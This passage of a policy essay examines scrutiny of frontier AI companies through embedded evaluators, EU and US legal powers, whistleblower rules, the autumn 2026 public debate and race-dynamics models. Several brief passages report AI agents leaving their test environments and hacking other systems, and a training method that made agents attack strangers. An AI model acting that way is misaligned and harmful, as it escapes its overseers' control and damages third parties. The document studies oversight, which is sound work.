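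Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

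Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but he concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise, and the published terms support that conclusion. He also thought Goodfire's work looked like a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. By early December, Anthropic had let in one team that had already published findings, while OpenAI's pilots were only beginning.

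### Is an invited evaluator independent?

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf attacked the whole idea in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published within days of Amodei's essay. He accepts that Amodei means well but thinks evaluators a company invites will end up serving it.

One obstacle to independent evaluation is pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and companies offer top engineers far more. He expects that an evaluator who worked beside Anthropic's staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the salary, would soon apply for a job there. Someone who hopes to be hired by the company has a reason not to offend it. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he suspects the money would come from people who had invested in Anthropic.

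Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors work inside some of the largest banks. Those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and a bank that defies them risks heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Karpf relies partly on Gyges (2026), who concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know it. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which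 Gyges considers a form of payment. Some of METR's funding has also come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

Some of these objections have good replies. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, or about $2 million per employee. Much of that will go to research costs, but METR is less likely to be outmatched on pay than Karpf assumes. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are meant to slow the revolving door. METR's policy is also to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, though it does not remove the conflict.

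METR's record is some evidence against capture as well. It criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it said Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold by July. It also told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, so that review did not test the hardest case, in which an evaluator's finding would cost the company billions.

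The Enron comparison supports Karpf's argument less than it seems to, because American law already required Enron to have an outside audit. The problem was that Andersen wasn't independent, since it also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to clients. METR earns no fees from Anthropic, so in this respect it is better placed than Andersen was. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

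Karpf and Gyges have a stronger argument about access that a company can revoke. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but embarrassment may not stop a company that believes its survival is at stake. Amodei partly accepts the point, since he wants governments to require other frontier companies to follow Anthropic's example. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

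More than 100 researchers and others, including Hinton and Russell, proposed remedies the day after Karpf's article appeared. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have no significant other business with the companies, and for their payment not to depend on what they find. Under its conditions, each company would admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, protection against lawsuits, and funding that continues even after an unflattering report. The process for redacting reports would have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

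OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions, such as using several organisations, but clearly not the one on access. The letter also calls for someone to codify and enforce the conditions, which no company can do convincingly for itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

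### What the law can force companies to show

Governments can demand evidence that a company would rather keep private. The table compares the main powers over frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

| | What outsiders can see | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on selling the model in the EU |
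| **California's SB 53** | The public sees safety frameworks and reports on new models; the state also receives incident reports | Companies set their own safety rules; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
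| **US Federal Trade Commission** | The agency can demand documents and testimony | The agency, subject to the courts | Binding orders, with fines for breaking them |

The European Union has the strongest of these powers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a company that refuses access. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The regulator can see the evidence, but most of it stays confidential.

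Europe's powers may soon get an early test. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption would cover such tests. If they are right, Europe's powers are weakest over models still in development, where Apollo expects some of the most serious dangers.

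California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not require an outside evaluator to check any of this, and the company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security.

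The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The law therefore mainly turns a company's public promises into duties that a court can enforce. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can still change it if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under existing law. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the agency, thinks it could use this power much more aggressively. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies and wanted to know about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony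 from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC's power to act against deception is harder to use on a company that makes no safety promises than on one that makes detailed promises the agency can check. The ban on unfair practices partly fills this gap because it applies whatever a company has promised. But the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial harm to consumers, and it may be hard to fit a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe into that test. The public will also learn little until the agency brings or settles a case.

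### Protecting people who speak up

Regulators can ask only about dangers they know of, so they depend partly on employees to report them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press exposed this, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the AI risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

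California's SB 53 fixes part of this problem. It protects employees who have good reason to believe their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, whether or not anything illegal has happened. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on the warning. A company that punishes them can face a lawsuit, and large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal warnings. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and each country sets its own penalties.

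California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence, or anyone who took it to a newspaper, would have to rely on weaker general laws. Embedded evaluators are not employees, so they depend on whatever protection they can negotiate with the company they are evaluating.

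## Is the current debate adequate?

Evidence from whistleblowers and regulators can reduce the danger only if people discuss it and act on it. The last premise of the case for scrutiny is that the present debate doesn't do this well enough. Many people agree that the debate is bad but disagree about what is wrong with it, so it helps to start with what a good debate would need.

For the debate to be adequate, people would have to know the main facts, such as what AI systems can do, what has already gone wrong and what the companies plan to build next. They would also have to hear from informed people who don't work for the companies. Participants would have to argue mainly about evidence rather than one another's motives, and companies or governments would have to be able to change their decisions as a result. A debate can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a country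 could discuss AI on television every night and still have no means of stopping a dangerous project.

### The events of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure researchers work under, but not fake. Coxon also said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such abilities.

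Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

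Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it was less new than the reaction suggested. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But that question set no time limit, so Hubinger's estimate, which covers only ten years, is considerably more alarming.

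Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar warning, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about one million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) offers two explanations in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One is that a public already angry about data centres was more ready to listen. The other is an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible each time people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

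The following weekend Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. According to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market debut.

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September. "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax," he wrote in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He compared fears of AI taking over to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

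Trump then moved from denying the danger to admitting that it needed managing, but he did not accept that the law should play much part. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

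The day before Trump spoke to the foreign leaders, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about Anthropic, timed for the company's stock-market debut. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The share sale went ahead anyway and raised over $81 billion, the most ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

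### What people learned, and from whom

The public learned a good deal that autumn about what people inside the AI companies believe. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks this was the real value of Coxon's post, although he rejects its most frightening claim. He considers some of Coxon's statements true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise, and thinks journalists too rarely told their audiences which were which. The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of wrongly telling people that software had gained human-level awareness. The Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, objects that the coverage left readers without enough answers.

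Much of this confusion concerns dates and probabilities. Marcus was replying to a television interview about whether humanity might be gone in five years. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction in the first four years would be about 4%, so even Hubinger would think humanity very likely to survive past 2030. A viewer who heard only that one expert predicted extinction and another denied it would not have learned that both men could be right about 2030.

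Insiders outnumbered independent voices. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Amodei and Altman all worked for an AI company or had just left one. The main exceptions were METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They investigated the Hugging Face attack, but relied on OpenAI for access.

The argument also quickly turned to motives and other personal matters, which have no bearing on whether anybody can control a superintelligence. Marcus describes people making false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and trying, without real evidence, to portray him as a Democratic operative. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump also made the dispute personal.

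### Did any decisions change?

Several companies changed course. Anthropic let in METR's team and later delayed a training run, and OpenAI put off selling shares. Governments also acted. By the end of September the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

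It is hard to say how much of this the public debate caused. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had frightened the industry before Coxon said anything. Public attention may mainly have made it easier for executives to do what some of them already wanted.

Changes that bind the companies have come more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

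### Is the debate too small and too late?

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio has gone further than most scientists in urging people to act without waiting for governments. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he called on safety-minded staff to resign.

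The best argument for this position compares the attention a danger receives with its size. If there were even a 1% chance of everyone dying, preventing it would deserve more of a legislature's time than almost anything else on its agenda. The decisions that create the risk are also being made now. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August and told reporters about it on 8 September, the day of Coxon's resignation. When people began to worry about Astra that week, OpenAI was already training the more powerful model.

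The complaint that the debate is too small was more convincing before September. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. They argued that this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an abstract catastrophe with their own lives. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

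Coxon's large audience is weak evidence against this, because viewing a post takes no effort. Lichtenberg's account of the data-centre backlash supports Trippenbach and colleagues, since it suggests that people listened to a warning about extinction partly because they were already worried about their electricity bills. Whether the attention lasts will matter more than its size at its peak.

The complaint that the debate comes too late is still reasonable. At the present rate of progress, if a debate takes two years to produce a law, companies will have replaced the systems it was about. A law can cover newer systems if its duties apply to any sufficiently capable model, but those duties have no effect until legislators pass it.

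### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics think the debate is about the wrong dangers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, argues that speculation about extinction diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that stories about an all-powerful future AI make it seem inevitable and distract people from asking who controls today's systems. Lennard identifies data centres and the use of AI in war as neglected subjects in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Mills reports a similar complaint from the business professor Ethan Mollick in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026).

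The best argument for focusing on AI's present harms is that attention is limited and these harms have identifiable victims. The Dutch tax authority, for example, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Journalists helped expose the scandal, and a reporter who spends a month on extinction risk can't spend that month on a case like this. A company may also find it cheaper to discuss future disasters than to compensate people who have already been harmed.

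The journal Nature took this side in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Critics would therefore have to show that extinction is extremely improbable, not just speculative, or that discussing it harms other work.

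Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this last claim. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

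The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. A positive number means that the headlines raised the rating.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
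| How much immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, and it did not recur in June. Every group still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

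This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But reading five headlines is very different from living through weeks of coverage like that of September 2026, and the experiments could not measure how editors, donors or legislators spend their time. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats distraction within institutions as an open question.

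News coverage gives some idea of which AI risks editors pay attention to. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.2% covered existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

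These figures are approximate, because the AI model that sorted the articles put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers had to leave out most articles behind paywalls. But errors of this size could hardly reverse the finding that, over those three years, journalists gave far more coverage to the harms AlgorithmWatch cares about than to extinction.

Lennard's complaint about data centres fits the numbers better, since only 1.9% of the articles covered environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that American outlets on the right wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while those on the left wrote most about its economic and environmental harms. Readers of different outlets may therefore come to the debate with different dangers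 in mind.

Both studies end almost two years before Coxon resigned, and existential risk must have taken a larger share of the coverage in September 2026. But the data-centre issue had grown too, and campaigns against this present harm had produced more tangible results than campaigns against superintelligence, which had gathered signatures but little else. Lichtenberg cites a count by the group Data Center Watch of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

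### Is the premise false?

A third group of critics thinks the debate rests on a mistake about the technology. In a New Yorker article from August 2025, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that building larger models was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and that companies were now mostly refining existing models. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenged the argument behind most predictions of doom, that an intelligence explosion will lead to superintelligence and then to a lethal failure of alignment.

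The chain is a good target for criticism because disaster requires all three steps to hold. Someone who thinks each step is unlikely can reasonably put the chance of disaster very low. But if each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be one in eight. That is slightly more than Hubinger's 10%, so moderate doubt about every step doesn't make the danger negligible.

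Progress since 2025, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, counts strongly against the claim that AI had stopped improving much. Refining models with reinforcement learning turned out to bring large gains. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research also makes the first step in the chain harder to dismiss, although the estimated speedup is well short of an intelligence explosion.

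Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, hold a version of this position that does not depend on AI staying weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful methods change the world only as fast as people can turn them into products, adopt them and reorganise their work, which takes decades. They also think an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to control as well as on its intelligence. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving cyber defences, than restrict who can build advanced models.

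The slow growth of American output per hour fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI can cause harm without wide adoption. If they are right, the debate should be calmer and more practical, but it should still cover how companies supervise their agents, since that determines how much power the agents have.

### Do the companies control the debate?

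Another complaint is about who is speaking. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls human extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Dave Karpf, who attacked Amodei's plan for evaluators, objects to a company setting the terms on which outsiders judge it. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who want to rush towards superintelligence and many who fear it belong to the same small intellectual movement, and that a dispute within this movement has therefore been mistaken for a debate across society.

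Cynics argue that AI companies issue warnings as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a further charge that Anthropic and OpenAI are inviting regulation that only large, established companies could afford to follow.

Coxon is a poor example of this. He told reporters that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The warnings didn't obviously please investors either, since AI shares fell after the executives called for restraint. In early September, reports suggested that Anthropic could be worth close to $2 trillion when it went public, but it started trading at $1.5 trillion. Many other things affect share prices,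 so this shows only that warnings aren't a reliable way to raise them.

A sincere warning can help the company that gives it. If the public learns about AI mostly from the people who build it, the builders influence which dangers seem serious and which remedies seem sensible. Amodei may believe everything in his essay, but it began the September debate from the assumption that companies like his would keep building frontier AI.

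Money is the other source of influence. Curi and colleagues report that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, said technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's federal disclosures show that it spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. These are small amounts for companies of their size. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

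Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

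The industry is funding both sides of the argument over regulation, though the side that wants less regulation has had more money. This supports the claim that companies have too much influence, but not that they all want the same thing. Spending is also an imperfect measure of influence, since voters may resent it and the RAISE Act passed despite the industry's opposition.

Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. There is some evidence for this in a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).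 Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. But Anthropic had also publicly supported California's SB 53 in 2025, before it became law. The center's charge that the company "quietly" weakened its safety pledges is also unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and explained it to journalists.

### Is the alarm excessive?

Trump's claim of a "hoax" is the crudest form of the view that people are too frightened. A hoax requires somebody to say what they know to be false, but the evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that Coxon and Hubinger believe in the danger, though they may be wrong about it. Coxon gave up shares, and Hubinger embarrassed his own employer in the months before it went public.

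A better argument is that fear does harm that nobody notices. The victims of a dangerous product that a regulator approved can be identified, but people who would have benefited from a product it blocked never find out, so regulators and voters tend to be too cautious about new technology. A badly drafted law could do a lot of damage this way. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw AI systems people already use, because it bans a list of "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence itself.

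The economic stakes are also high. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, so a sudden halt would hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reason for carrying on was that China would not pause. His argument doesn't depend on the alarm being excessive, since a person can think the danger is real and the race unavoidable.

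So far there is little sign that alarm has held back innovation. Two months after the warnings, Anthropic raised more money in its stock-market debut than any company before it, and released new models the same month. Local opposition to data centres has probably slowed the industry more than alarm has, and residents mostly object to the cost of electricity and the effect on their towns. If Congress passed a broad ban, the case that alarm holds back innovation would be much stronger.

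### Which positions are compatible?

Miotti, Torres, Marcus and Guillaume Verdon are among the people who signed the statement against Anthropic. Miotti thinks the world is doing far too little about superintelligence, while Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, wants fewer restraints. They could all sign because the statement says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control and builds the technology anyway, without asserting that the warning is correct. Someone who believes the warning can call this reckless, and a sceptic can call it hypocritical.

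The experiments found that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. The two concerns compete for time and money, but some remedies address both. For example, rules that make companies report serious incidents would help to expose an unfair algorithm as well as an agent that has escaped supervision. The complaint about corporate influence is compatible with every other position, because a company can distort a debate by exaggerating a danger or by hiding it.

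The real disagreements are about what is likely to happen. If Newport is right that current methods will not lead to superintelligence, ControlAI is wasting its effort, and the people who call the alarm excessive are right about the main point. If AI keeps improving as it did in 2026, the debate has started late. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, and the companies hold most of that evidence. People who think Anthropic is exaggerating the danger and people who think it is playing the danger down have equal reason to want the material it removed from METR's report.

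Even if all sides agreed that better information is needed, they would disagree about giving governments the power to decide whether superintelligence is built. ControlAI wants governments to be able to forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such controls would concentrate power over AI in a few hands and make society less resilient, and Verdon would see them as a threat to progress.

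## Could openness make the race more dangerous?

Competitors and criminals want AI companies' evidence about frontier AI as much as the public does. Scrutiny could backfire by showing companies how close their rivals are or by giving attackers information they can use. Talking about a race might even help to start one. How serious these dangers are depends on what people publish, when, and who sees it.

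### What rivals learn about each other

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which teams gain speed by giving up precautions. They compared races in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and found that information had a surprising effect.

Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability ranges from 0 to 2, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to its score. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take every precaution.

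If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large safety risks because it would probably lose otherwise. A slightly stronger team must then give up some precautions to stay ahead of it, and so must teams stronger still. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x/(en − e + 1)*, up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. In this two-team example, that is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 therefore accepts a 75% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, while a team with a capability of 2 takes no risk. The stronger team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are fairly weak. The average risk of disaster is 33%.

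If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has chosen safety level *s*. The other team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s − Δ*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s − Δ* to that team, while letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*. It therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is no more than *Δ/e*. With a lead of 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, however capable both teams are. The average risk rises to 42%.

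The table applies the same formulas to other races between two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) and maximum capability (*µ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

Ignorance of capability is always safest, but AI companies can no longer choose it because they constantly test their models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that researchers did not know how hard AI was and so did not know their own capability. Companies can now choose only between the last two columns, and the third row shows that secrecy can be more dangerous than openness when enmity is low and skill matters little.

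### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two competing states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability *1/(1 + exp(−md))*, where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

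Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when small leads are decisive, because two states that discover they are evenly matched both abandon precautions. Public knowledge is safer when leads are less decisive, because cutting corners then gains a state too little to be worthwhile, and states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. In the main example, which assumes high enmity, the change from one case to the other comes at an *m* of about 6.

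History offers examples of both effects. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the American government that it was behind in a close contest, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had not been hurrying. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not a test of it. South Africa's secrecy also made it harder for other countries to stop the programme, which is an argument against secrecy.

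A lead in the race probably becomes more decisive as research becomes more predictable. Physicists published important results on nuclear fission until a bomb began to look feasible, then started keeping them secret. If AI has reached a similar stage, news about a rival's unreleased model is more dangerous now than it was ten years ago. The argument hardly applies to models already on sale, because companies advertise what those can do.

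Neither model includes any way to cooperate. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down in response to each other, but they see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, and secrecy makes slowing down harder. Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder. Information about capabilities may therefore be necessary for reaching an agreement to slow down, even though it may make a race more dangerous without one.

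### Warnings that also reveal progress

Companies have a reason to hurry when they learn that a rival has built something powerful, but learning that the technology is dangerous gives them a reason to be careful. If one company reports that a training method made its agents attack strangers, others using that method have good reason to stop.

Many warnings contain both kinds of news. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of special access for security experts. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's announcement caused the expansion. In a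 clearer case of news speeding up a rival, OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

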